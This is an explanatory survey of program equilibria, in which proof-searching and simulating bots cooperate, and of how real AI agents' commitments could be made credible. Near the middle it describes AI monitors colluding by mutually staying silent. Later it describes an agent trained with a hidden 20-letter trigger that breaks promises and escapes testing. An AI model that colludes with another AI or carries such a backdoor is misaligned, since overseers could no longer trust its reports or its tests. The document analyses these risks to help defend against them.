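Text comparison can enforce much more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem with two conditions. The players must be able to reach the payoffs by randomizing independently, and each player must get at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1 for each player.

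To enforce such payoffs, each program checks that the other player has submitted the expected text. If so, it plays its part of the agreed plan. Otherwise, it plays the action that holds the other player to its minimax payoff. For example, player 1's program might defect two-thirds of the time against a program that always cooperates with it. Player 1 then earns 4.33 on average and player 2 earns 1. Player 2 cannot gain by submitting a different program, because player 1's program would then always defect.

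Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a related result, the commitment folk theorem, in 2010. Their players choose commitment devices, which could be contracts as well as programs, and each device's action depends on the device the other player has chosen. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that Tennenholtz's model lets a program randomize while it runs, whereas the 2010 model lets players choose at random among devices that do not randomize. Players in the 2010 model can also decide whether to make their devices readable.

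Two players can coordinate without a mediator by choosing their devices at random. Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together. One gets 2 from a concert and 1 from a film, the other gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they go to different places. If each tosses a coin to decide where to go, they meet only half the time and average 0.75 each. Instead, each can choose a device marked 0 or 1. The devices send both friends to the concert if the marks match and to the film if they differ. If each friend picks a mark at random, the concert and the film are equally likely, and neither friend can change those odds by choosing a particular mark. They always meet, and each averages 1.5.

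### Cooperating when there is a proof

A program can also analyze what the other program will do, so small differences in wording don't matter. Critch and colleagues describe one such program, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which later work calls DupocBot. It checks whether each string of up to *k* characters is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

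The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The system can express facts about programs because numbers can encode programs and proofs. The limit *k* has to be large enough for useful proofs to fit. Ten characters are too few even to prove what a program that always gives the same answer will do, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are more than enough for that.

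No opponent can exploit DupocBot and leave it with the payoff of 0. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the other program does cooperate.

When two copies of DupocBot meet, both find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate, if *k* is large enough. This result is less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof about a proof, and so on without end, and that would make both searches fail. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

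### How Löb's theorem resolves the circle

Let *C* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If *C* has a short enough proof, each program finds it and cooperates, so *C* is true. This implication is itself provable in the formal system from the programs' code.

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like Peano Arithmetic can prove "if *C* has a proof, then *C* is true" about a statement *C* only if it can also prove *C* itself. This is surprising because it seems harmless to assume that anything with a proof is true.

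The argument avoids an endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "If *L* has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one. Combining this fact with *L* gives a proof of *C*.
2. If *C* has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate.
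3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if *L* has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what *L* states, so the system has now proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, both programs cooperate. Writing out the whole argument in the formal system produces the proof of *C* that they were looking for.

In 2019, Critch published a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It shows that the proof fits within *k* characters once *k* is above some threshold.

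The two programs don't have to be identical. Barasz and colleagues studied the same rule without a length limit and called it FairBot. They show that two versions of FairBot cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or, in many cases, different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Its second check needs a slightly stronger formal system than Peano Arithmetic, because proving that FairBot defects means proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails.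 Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this, since it cannot prove that it is free of contradictions.

Searching through every string for a proof is impractically slow, because the time required grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds in any search order. If both programs started with the proof of mutual cooperation, they would find it in a fraction of a second. But a programmer can arrange this only if the programs' designs are similar enough for the prepared proof to apply.

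### A more trusting program does worse

Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, or "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which later work calls CupodBot. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates. Even so, for large *k*, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so the argument from Löb's theorem works as it does for DupocBot, with defection in place of cooperation.

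Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to human institutions. Two organizations might be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then became more open with each other, each could come to expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions first adopt a policy of cooperating when there is good evidence that the other side will cooperate, and only then become more open. This advice is based on an analogy with the theorems, not on evidence from real institutions.

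### Running the other program

A program could instead simulate the other program and copy its action. Two programs that always did this would never finish, because each would simulate the other simulating it. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this by having the program cooperate without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

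When two of these programs meet, each may start a chain of simulations. Every program in a chain has a probability ε of cooperating without running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. If ε is 5%, the average chain involves 20 program runs, including the original. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that action, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

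The value of ε must be low enough that a player cannot profit by submitting a different program. A program that always defects gets 5 when the ε program cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε, and 1 when the ε program simulates it and copies its defection. Its average payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is no more than the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2.

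A program that randomizes can sometimes do better, because it may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual game. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p*, drawing independently each time it runs. The ε program then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The randomizing player's average payoff is

3*pq* + (1 − *p*)(5*q* + 1 − *q*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*².

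Always cooperating (*p* = 1) gives a payoff of 3. The payoff is concave in *p*, so *p* = 1 is optimal if the slope there is at least zero. That slope is 1 − 3ε, so randomizing does not raise the payoff if ε is at most 1/3.

| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Best probability of cooperating | Payoff at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 1.20 | 100% | 3.00 |
| **40%** | 2.60 | 83% | 3.02 |
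| **50%** | 3.00 | 50% | 3.13 |
| **60%** | 3.40 | 0% | 3.40 |

These two cases cover every program that finishes running and receives the same input in a simulation as in the actual game, because such a program must cooperate with the same probability in both. If the inputs differed, a program could cooperate in simulations and defect in the actual game, earning 5 every time.

Simulating a program doesn't require understanding how it works, and a simulator treats programs that act alike the same way. It can also cooperate with a program that looks for proofs, as Oesterheld (2022) discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Suppose DupocBot looks for a proof that the ε program is certain to cooperate. If one exists, DupocBot cooperates, and so does the ε program, either outright or by copying DupocBot. A proof that the ε program cooperates would therefore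 guarantee that it does, so Löb's theorem applies again.

### Simulation with three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations. When ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end.

A program could simulate just one of the other programs, chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3, including themselves, and taking 8 for themselves alone. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 both choose to give and player 1 takes nothing, everyone gets 6.

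If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 from it. Its payoff falls below 6 only if player 3 also stops cooperating, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1's program simulates only player 2's program and finds that it defects, player 1's program can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3, and so which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence and simulates all the programs on the rest. This lowers the count, so the simulations must end. The programs can also look back more than one step, as if playing a repeated game with a visible history. A program cannot detect how many numbers have been removed,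 so it cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs with this shared randomness. It covers any payoffs the players can reach together, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without shared randomness, their programs still support more equilibria than Oesterheld's, but Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can then achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. However, in games like the three-player example, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the players' actions, the programs can sustain full cooperation even without shared randomness. No one yet knows exactly which equilibria simulation can support in general.

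### Checking the proofs by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a preprint by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), translates the theory of programs with limited proof searches into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but Lean's small central checker verifies each proof, so readers don't have to rely on the agents for the proofs' validity. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions capture the intended game.

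The project refuted an example given by Critch and colleagues, in which a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They thought this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates, but it defects against every program if its limit on proof length is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes the statement true because its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds such a proof.

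Duclaux and colleagues also determined what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. The two programs look the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. But the proof system might treat the two actions differently, so that a statement about defection has a longer proof than the matching statement about cooperation.

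Duclaux and colleagues therefore chose a proof system that treats the actions symmetrically. It represents cooperation and defection by the numbers 0 and 1 without specifying which is which, so swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. If DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, CupodBot finds the mirror-image proof that DupocBot defects, and if one search fails, so does the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the length limit. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Their argument covers this proof system, and a less symmetrical one would need its own argument.

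Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among 12 programs, counting each program's pairing with its own copy. The other nine remain undecided because they depend on whether there is a short proof that a search has failed. DupocBot can establish that another program's search fails only by finding a proof of that fact within its own length limit, and nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. The same question determines whether two copies of PrudentBot with equal length limits cooperate or defect.

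### What if programs can see only part of each other?

Few real agents can read each other's complete code. One might be able to ask another questions without seeing how it works, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge by giving each program a belief about the other, which is a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces in the other. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the correct program, and with no transparency, it is the same whatever the other player submits.

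Each program in this model has a caution level α and cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. For example, if a version of DupocBot assigns an 80% probability to facing a copy of itself and 20% to facing a program that always defects, it cooperates at a caution level of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Its guarantee against exploitation no longer holds, because the opponent it cooperates with may be the one that always defects.

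Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of information don't help at all. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it has submitted and whatever that program might observe, it could switch to another program that takes any action the player wants but looks the same to the other side. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly those of the pure Nash equilibria in the original game. This is because the other program receives the same belief after the switch and so takes the same action. Each player can therefore switch to its best response to that action, just as it could without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

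The proof treats each player separately, so one such player is enough to prevent cooperation in a pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. That player always defects, since its program can do so without affecting the other program's action. The other player then defects too, because cooperating would give it 0, while a program that always defects would guarantee it at least 1.

If a player knows which questions will be used to test its program, it can change how the program behaves everywhere else without being detected, as long as the program still answers those questions correctly. Tests give the other player useful information only if the program cannot distinguish them from the actual game.

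### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues also ran computer experiments with eight programs. Two always take the same action, four simulate the other program against simple opponents, and the other two are DupocBot and CupodBot. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

With full transparency, both players always cooperate in some equilibria and always defect in others. There is also a single mixed equilibrium, in which mutual cooperation has probability 11/18 and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

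To see which equilibria might emerge, the researchers simulated populations in which programs become more common if they earn more than average. All 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mix of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. Many still contained some programs that always cooperate, and all contained DupocBot.

The researchers then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They measured it as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes on average. Programs are hard to tell apart under behavioral signals if they act alike, and under syntactic signals if their code is similar. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared.

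| Caution level | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioral signals, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges with behavioral signals, where they cycled and cooperated only part of the time.

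Two pairings among the eight programs are undecided, so these results assume that proofs of a failed search exceed the length limit. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but each caution level no longer has a single threshold.

The thresholds are specific to this small collection of programs. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes only three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The equilibria in the experiments only have to withstand a player switching to one of the other seven programs, but real players could choose from far more, including ones written to look trustworthy. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always supports more cooperation.

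### Too many equilibria, and no best program

Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, even when each can read the other's code, because a player can do no better than defect against a program that always defects. The folk theorem also allows mutual cooperation and a range of other outcomes, including the equilibrium in which player 1 gets 4.33 and player 2 gets 1. Readable code makes all these outcomes possible but does not help the players agree on one. Each player might submit a program that enforces its own preferred split, and the two programs would then punish each other for not matching.

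Simulations of populations can suggest which equilibrium to expect, but the result depends on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one particular proof-searching program, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several attractive outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem but don't solve that problem.

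No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not find a convincing definition of an optimal program that excludes them from consideration.

### From short programs to neural networks

Each of these programs follows a rule that fits in a few lines. A neural network's behavior depends on a huge number of numerical weights, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large one may be difficult or impossible. DupocBot would then defect against a network that was going to cooperate, because it couldn't find a proof of this.

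Simulation avoids the need for proof, but a player must be able to run the other player's network on the same input that network would receive in the actual game. The player must also know that this is the network the other player will use. Barasz and colleagues consider the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup, and conclude that their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

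Machine learning experiments came late to this field. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified only one published study that applied machine learning to program equilibrium. That study used Oesterheld's design, and the system learned only a few settings. Cooper and colleagues suggest that written instructions could also serve as programs, with a language model interpreting them. These commitments would be easy to read, but the model might not follow them as reliably as a computer runs ordinary code.

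### Cooperation at someone else's expense

The same conditional commitments can help players collude against third parties. The two firms in the first section each produce 4 units and earn 16 when they choose independently. Suppose each firm instead submits a program that produces 3 units if the other program is an exact copy, and 4 otherwise. Each firm then earns 18, while customers get 6 units at a price of 6 instead of 8 units at a price of 4. Neither firm has a reason to switch, because a firm that submitted a different program would face a rival producing 4 units and could earn at most 16.

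Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that are supposed to monitor or challenge each other. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation then means that both stay silent, which defeats the purpose of the monitoring. A designer who wants to prevent this would try to keep transparency between the systems below the level at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The designer could still inspect both systems, since people can have access to code that the systems cannot see.

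## What could make a real AI agent's commitment believable?

In a program game, each player knows exactly which program the other has submitted and that this program will choose the action. Someone dealing with a real AI agent rarely knows either. The agent's owner can retrain it, change its instructions or send a different agent, usually without the other side noticing. Economists studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed, because firms also act through people whose instructions outsiders may not see.

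### Sending an agent with different goals

An owner who would be unwilling to carry out a threat can hire someone who would be willing. Schelling gave the example of criminals who use sadists to collect extortion money. An ordinary manager can serve the same purpose if their pay contract gives them a different goal from the owner's. John Vickers analysed such contracts in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd did so in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

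In the first section's example, two firms face a price of 12 minus their total output and have no production costs. Suppose one owner hires a manager to choose the output, under a contract that has the manager maximize profit plus a bonus of 3 per unit. If the rival makes *q* units, the manager's best output is (15 − *q*)/2 instead of (12 − *q*)/2. The rival, without such a contract, still responds to an output of *x* with (12 − *x*)/2. The only outputs that are best responses to each other are 6 for the manager and 3 for the rival. The price is 3 and the owner's firm earns 18 before the bonus, just as if the owner had committed to 6 units.

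Paying the full bonus would cost 18 and leave the owner with nothing. But a manager who receives 1% of the profit plus 0.03 per unit has the same incentives and costs the owner only 0.36. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners adjust the fixed part of the salary so that total pay matches what the manager could earn elsewhere. The contracts in their model reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue, which has the same effect as a bonus per unit because it makes the manager ignore part of the production cost.

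If both owners can offer a bonus, each owner's best bonus is (12 − the other's bonus)/4, so both choose 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and the price falls to 2.4. The table compares this bonus with no bonus and lists the row firm's profit first.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Bonus of 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The choice between these two contracts is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the bonus in the role of defection.

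Delegation has the opposite effect when firms compete on price. In the earlier example where each firm's sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's, both firms charge 4 and earn 16 without delegation. With delegation, each owner wants a manager who keeps the price high, because this encourages the rival to raise its price too. In equilibrium, each owner bases the manager's reward on profit minus 4 per unit sold. Both managers then charge 8, and each firm earns 32.

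AI agents may help people commit in a similar way. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which participants delegated their play to autonomous agents. Delegation seemed to work as a commitment because it kept participants from changing course during the game when they reacted emotionally to what others did.

### Contracts that are secret or easy to change

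Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract. If the rival can't see the bonus, the bonus can't influence the rival's output. Against a rival that makes 4 units, a manager with a bonus of 3 would make 5.5 and earn the firm 13.75, while a manager who maximized profit would earn it 16. The owner therefore offers no bonus, and the outcome is the same as it was before bonuses were introduced.

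Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. A contract term meant only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the owner. For example, if everyone knows that salespeople need a commission to work hard, rivals can expect aggressive selling without seeing their contracts.

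A rival may also notice that it is dealing with a hired agent, even if it can't see the contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show how this can help a player in a sequential game. In their example, player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept a low offer, so player 1 makes one.

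Now suppose player 2 can pay an agent to respond, under a lenient contract that rewards accepting any offer or a tough one that rewards refusing low offers. Player 1 gets $1 from a high offer, $5 from a low offer that is accepted and nothing from one that is refused, so it makes a high offer if it thinks the probability of a tough contract is at least 4/5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that player 1 should expect a tough contract, because player 2 could accept low offers without paying an agent. The game has another equilibrium in which player 2 hires no one, because player 1 would assume that any agent was probably lenient. That assumption seems more reasonable for AI agents, which many people use just for convenience.

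Even a public contract may fail if the owner and agent can change it after the other player has moved. If player 1 makes a low offer to a tough agent, refusing leaves the owner and agent with nothing, while accepting brings in $1, so they can both gain by dropping the contract and sharing the dollar. Player 1 expects this and makes a low offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, conclude that such contracts have no strategic effect if nothing hinders renegotiation.

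One solution is a third party who can't see the offer. Suppose player 2 responds to the offer personally but has agreed to pay the third party a fee, which falls by slightly more than $1 if player 2 refuses the offer. Player 2 then does better by refusing a low offer but still accepts a high one. After a low offer, player 2 and the third party would both gain if the third party reduced the fee for accepting. But player 2 would ask for the same reduction after a high offer, when granting it would only cost the third party money. The third party can't tell which offer was made, so if it expects a high one, it won't reduce the fee.

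This works in some games but not in others. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) likewise found in *Competing Vertical Structures* that a public contract with an agent can sometimes commit the owner even when the two can secretly renegotiate it. In their model, the agents have private information, and the result depends on how each agent's best action responds to the other's and how those actions affect the opposing owner.

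### The owner can replace the agent

An AI agent's owner can usually change its prompt without anyone's consent, whereas a human manager can refuse to change a contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible, but an AI agent's instructions rarely are. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the agent "is not fixed at the moment of delegation".

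If one of the two firms uses an AI agent that always makes 6 units, the owner is still tempted, as the leader is, to cut back once the rival has settled on 3, and can do so by switching agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* when they note that even if developers modify an agent to keep a commitment, the user could shut it down.

Owners have good reasons to keep this power. Chan and colleagues also propose oversight layers, which let a person reject an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which undo them. Both can limit the damage from a malfunctioning agent, but a seller can't rely on an order that the buyer may cancel at will. The parties could instead agree in advance on narrow grounds for cancellation. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a transaction is reversed only if an independent third party finds that one agent has tricked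 the other into ignoring its rules.

A commitment device for an AI agent therefore has to prevent the owner from replacing or overriding the agent, or impose a substantial loss on the owner for doing so. The table lists the main options.

| Device | What it binds | What the other side can check | How the owner can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen weights or a published policy** | One file or document | Whether the file or document has changed | Change the prompt, or use another model |
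| **Attested hardware** | The software on one machine | Which code and model the machine is running | Use a copy elsewhere, or switch off the machine |
| **Cryptographic proof** | An output to a particular model and input | That the model produced the output | Act without providing a proof |
| **Smart contract or escrow** | Money or digital assets | The terms and the deposit | Accept the loss |
| **Liable principal** | A person's or company's assets | Who answers for the agent | Have no assets, or stay out of a court's reach |
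| **Identity with a track record** | Future business | Past behavior under that name | Start again under a new name |

### What weights and tests reveal

A developer can freeze a neural network's weights and publish a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then check it against the hash, but this doesn't show that a particular agent is using those weights.

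Much of an agent's behavior also depends on things other than its weights. Chan and colleagues distinguish between instances of an agent, which may share a model but have different users, tools, memories and interaction histories. A firm could truthfully publish its agent's weights and then change the prompt from "make 6 units" to "make 4.5". A published policy, such as a promise that the agent never renegotiates, is cheap talk if nothing enforces it.

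Even someone who has an agent's weights and prompt can't tell what it will do just by reading them. A large neural network has no line of code that states when it will cooperate, as DupocBot does. Its answers come from billions of arithmetic operations, and the same weights contribute to many unrelated answers. Researchers can identify some internal patterns that correspond to concepts and trace parts of some calculations, but they can't yet use this to predict a large model's behavior on every input. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be difficult even to put a useful limit on how likely an agent is to ever violate a safety constraint.

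Running an agent shows what it does in the cases tested. An agent that broke its promises 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, but only if the real situations resemble the tests. Suppose a developer has trained the agent to break its promises whenever its input contains a certain string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of that length, so testers would almost certainly miss the trigger. Passing the tests also proves little if the owner knows them in advance, as with the undetectable deviations in the previous section.

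Commitments are particularly hard to test because they matter most when keeping them requires giving up a lot. An exercise with imaginary money may not show what the agent would do with real money at stake, and it can't show whether the owner would intervene.

An outside expert could do the testing and issue a certificate, but customers then have to trust the expert. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A certificate can also go out of date as an agent gains new tools or memories.

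### Proving which model is running

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the computer's owner. The processor can also sign a statement of which code it is running, which is called remote attestation. The other side can check that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the hashes of the code and model match the expected ones.

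*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which these protections slowed Nvidia's Hopper processors by at most 7%. The technology is already on the market, but researchers have broken into such environments by exploiting clues such as the timing of memory use. The user also has to trust the manufacturer.

Attestation could help with a common problem in buying work from an AI agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a buyer who sees only the finished work, not which model the seller chose or how much effort it put in. Suppose a task is worth 10 to the buyer if it succeeds. A good model costs the seller 2 and succeeds 90% of the time, while a cheap one costs 0.5 and succeeds 60% of the time. If the seller receives a share *s* of the value, it earns on average 9*s* − 2 with the good model and 6*s* − 0.5 with the cheap one. The seller prefers the good model only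 if *s* is above one half.

Giving the seller half leaves the buyer with 4.5 on average. The buyer does better by paying just enough to cover the cost of the cheap model, which leaves 5.5. If the seller can prove which model it is running, the buyer can pay 2 for the good one and keep 7. Paying slightly more than 2 would leave both better off, so the seller has a reason to offer the proof.

Attestation covers only the machine that provides it, so the owner could still run a different agent elsewhere and act on that agent's decisions. To prevent this, the other side could accept only messages signed with a key that never leaves the protected environment. The owner could still switch off the machine, but couldn't sign a different answer with that key.

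Trusted execution environments also let an AI agent commit to forgetting information, which people can hardly do. A buyer may want to inspect a secret formula before paying for it, but has no need to pay after reading it. Schlegel and Sun suggest letting the buyer's AI agent inspect the formula inside a protected environment that deletes it if the buyer declines. The seller must be sure that no hidden copy survives. Schlegel and Sun analyse this idea with game theory and have not run a market that uses it.

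A cryptographic proof can link an output to a model without relying on special hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each output, the owner generates a proof that those weights and a stated input produce that output. The other side can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which makes the method hard to use with large models.

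DupocBot looks for proofs about what another program will do, whereas a proof of this kind shows only what a model did with a single input. Such a proof commits the owner only if the other side rejects outputs that come without one. The parties also need to fix the input and any random numbers in advance. Otherwise, the owner could run the model many times and submit the result it liked best.

### Putting money at stake

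An owner can also leave the agent free to act and deposit money that the owner forfeits if the agent breaks a promise. Others then don't need to inspect the agent, because the penalty applies whichever model the owner uses.

In the duopoly, an owner that has promised to make 6 units raises its profit by 2.25 if it breaks the promise when the rival makes 3. If the rival doubts the promise and makes 4, the owner raises its profit by 4 if it also makes 4 units. A deposit of more than 4 therefore leaves only the equilibrium with outputs of 6 and 3. With a deposit between 2.25 and 4, the rival could be right either to believe the promise or to doubt it.

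In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the money until the agreed conditions are met. A smart contract does this automatically. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers, and usually nobody, including its creator, can change it once it is running. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI agent can use an ordinary smart contract to promise a payment, and the recipient can check the terms on the blockchain.

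The main obstacle is getting reliable information into the contract. A smart contract can check whether a digital payment has arrived, but not how many units a factory has produced. Someone has to report that figure, so the commitment is only as reliable as the report.

An assurance contract makes each person's contribution depend on everyone else's. Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 3 to each of ten agents. An agent that pledges 2 on condition that all ten do so gains 1 if the project goes ahead and gets its money back otherwise. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses a similar rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could use such contracts to fund joint projects, though an agent that misunderstands its owner's wishes might commit money to a project the owner doesn't support.

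### Someone who answers for the agent

An ordinary legal contract can put more than a deposit at stake. AI agents are not legal entities, so the contract has to bind the person or company that owns the agent. The owner is still bound after replacing the agent, but the other side has to be able to find the owner, prove the breach and collect damages.

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, confirming someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's license plate, which lets the authorities trace the owner without displaying the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could likewise reveal the identity only in a dispute. Banks already check customers' identities and many websites require logins, but Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for dealings between agents.

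An owner may also be unable to keep a promise because someone else controls the account the agent uses. For example, a shopping site could block a customer's AI agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes protecting an agent's right to act for a user only if the agent meets verifiable standards for limiting risk and accepting responsibility. This would make it harder for platforms to interfere and give owners a reason to invest in safeguards.

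A good track record can replace some of these legal mechanisms, for the reasons given in the reputation models, but only if the agent can't easily discard its name. Chan and colleagues propose giving each agent instance a unique identifier that could carry its certificates and link it to any sub-agents it creates. The identifier would need cryptographic protection so that other agents couldn't copy it.

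In the earlier example of payment in advance, the seller earns 1 by delivering and 2 by keeping the customer's money. If it can buy a new and equally trusted name for *K*, cheating every customer earns it 2 − *K* per sale, which is more than it earns by delivering if *K* is less than 1. A marketplace can raise the cost of a new name by requiring newcomers to leave a deposit or start with small orders.

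A model update can make an agent's record misleading even if the agent keeps its name, because the record describes the old model's behavior. It may be better to attach the reputation to the company behind the agent, since the company remains after the update and stands to lose future business if the new model behaves badly.

### When automatic contracts help one player exploit another

Smart contracts can enforce threats as well as promises. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as removing some of its owner's future options from the game tree. If only one player can use a contract, that player becomes a Stackelberg leader. If two players use contracts in turn, the first contract can depend on what the second one contains, so the first player can threaten to punish the other for choosing the wrong contract.

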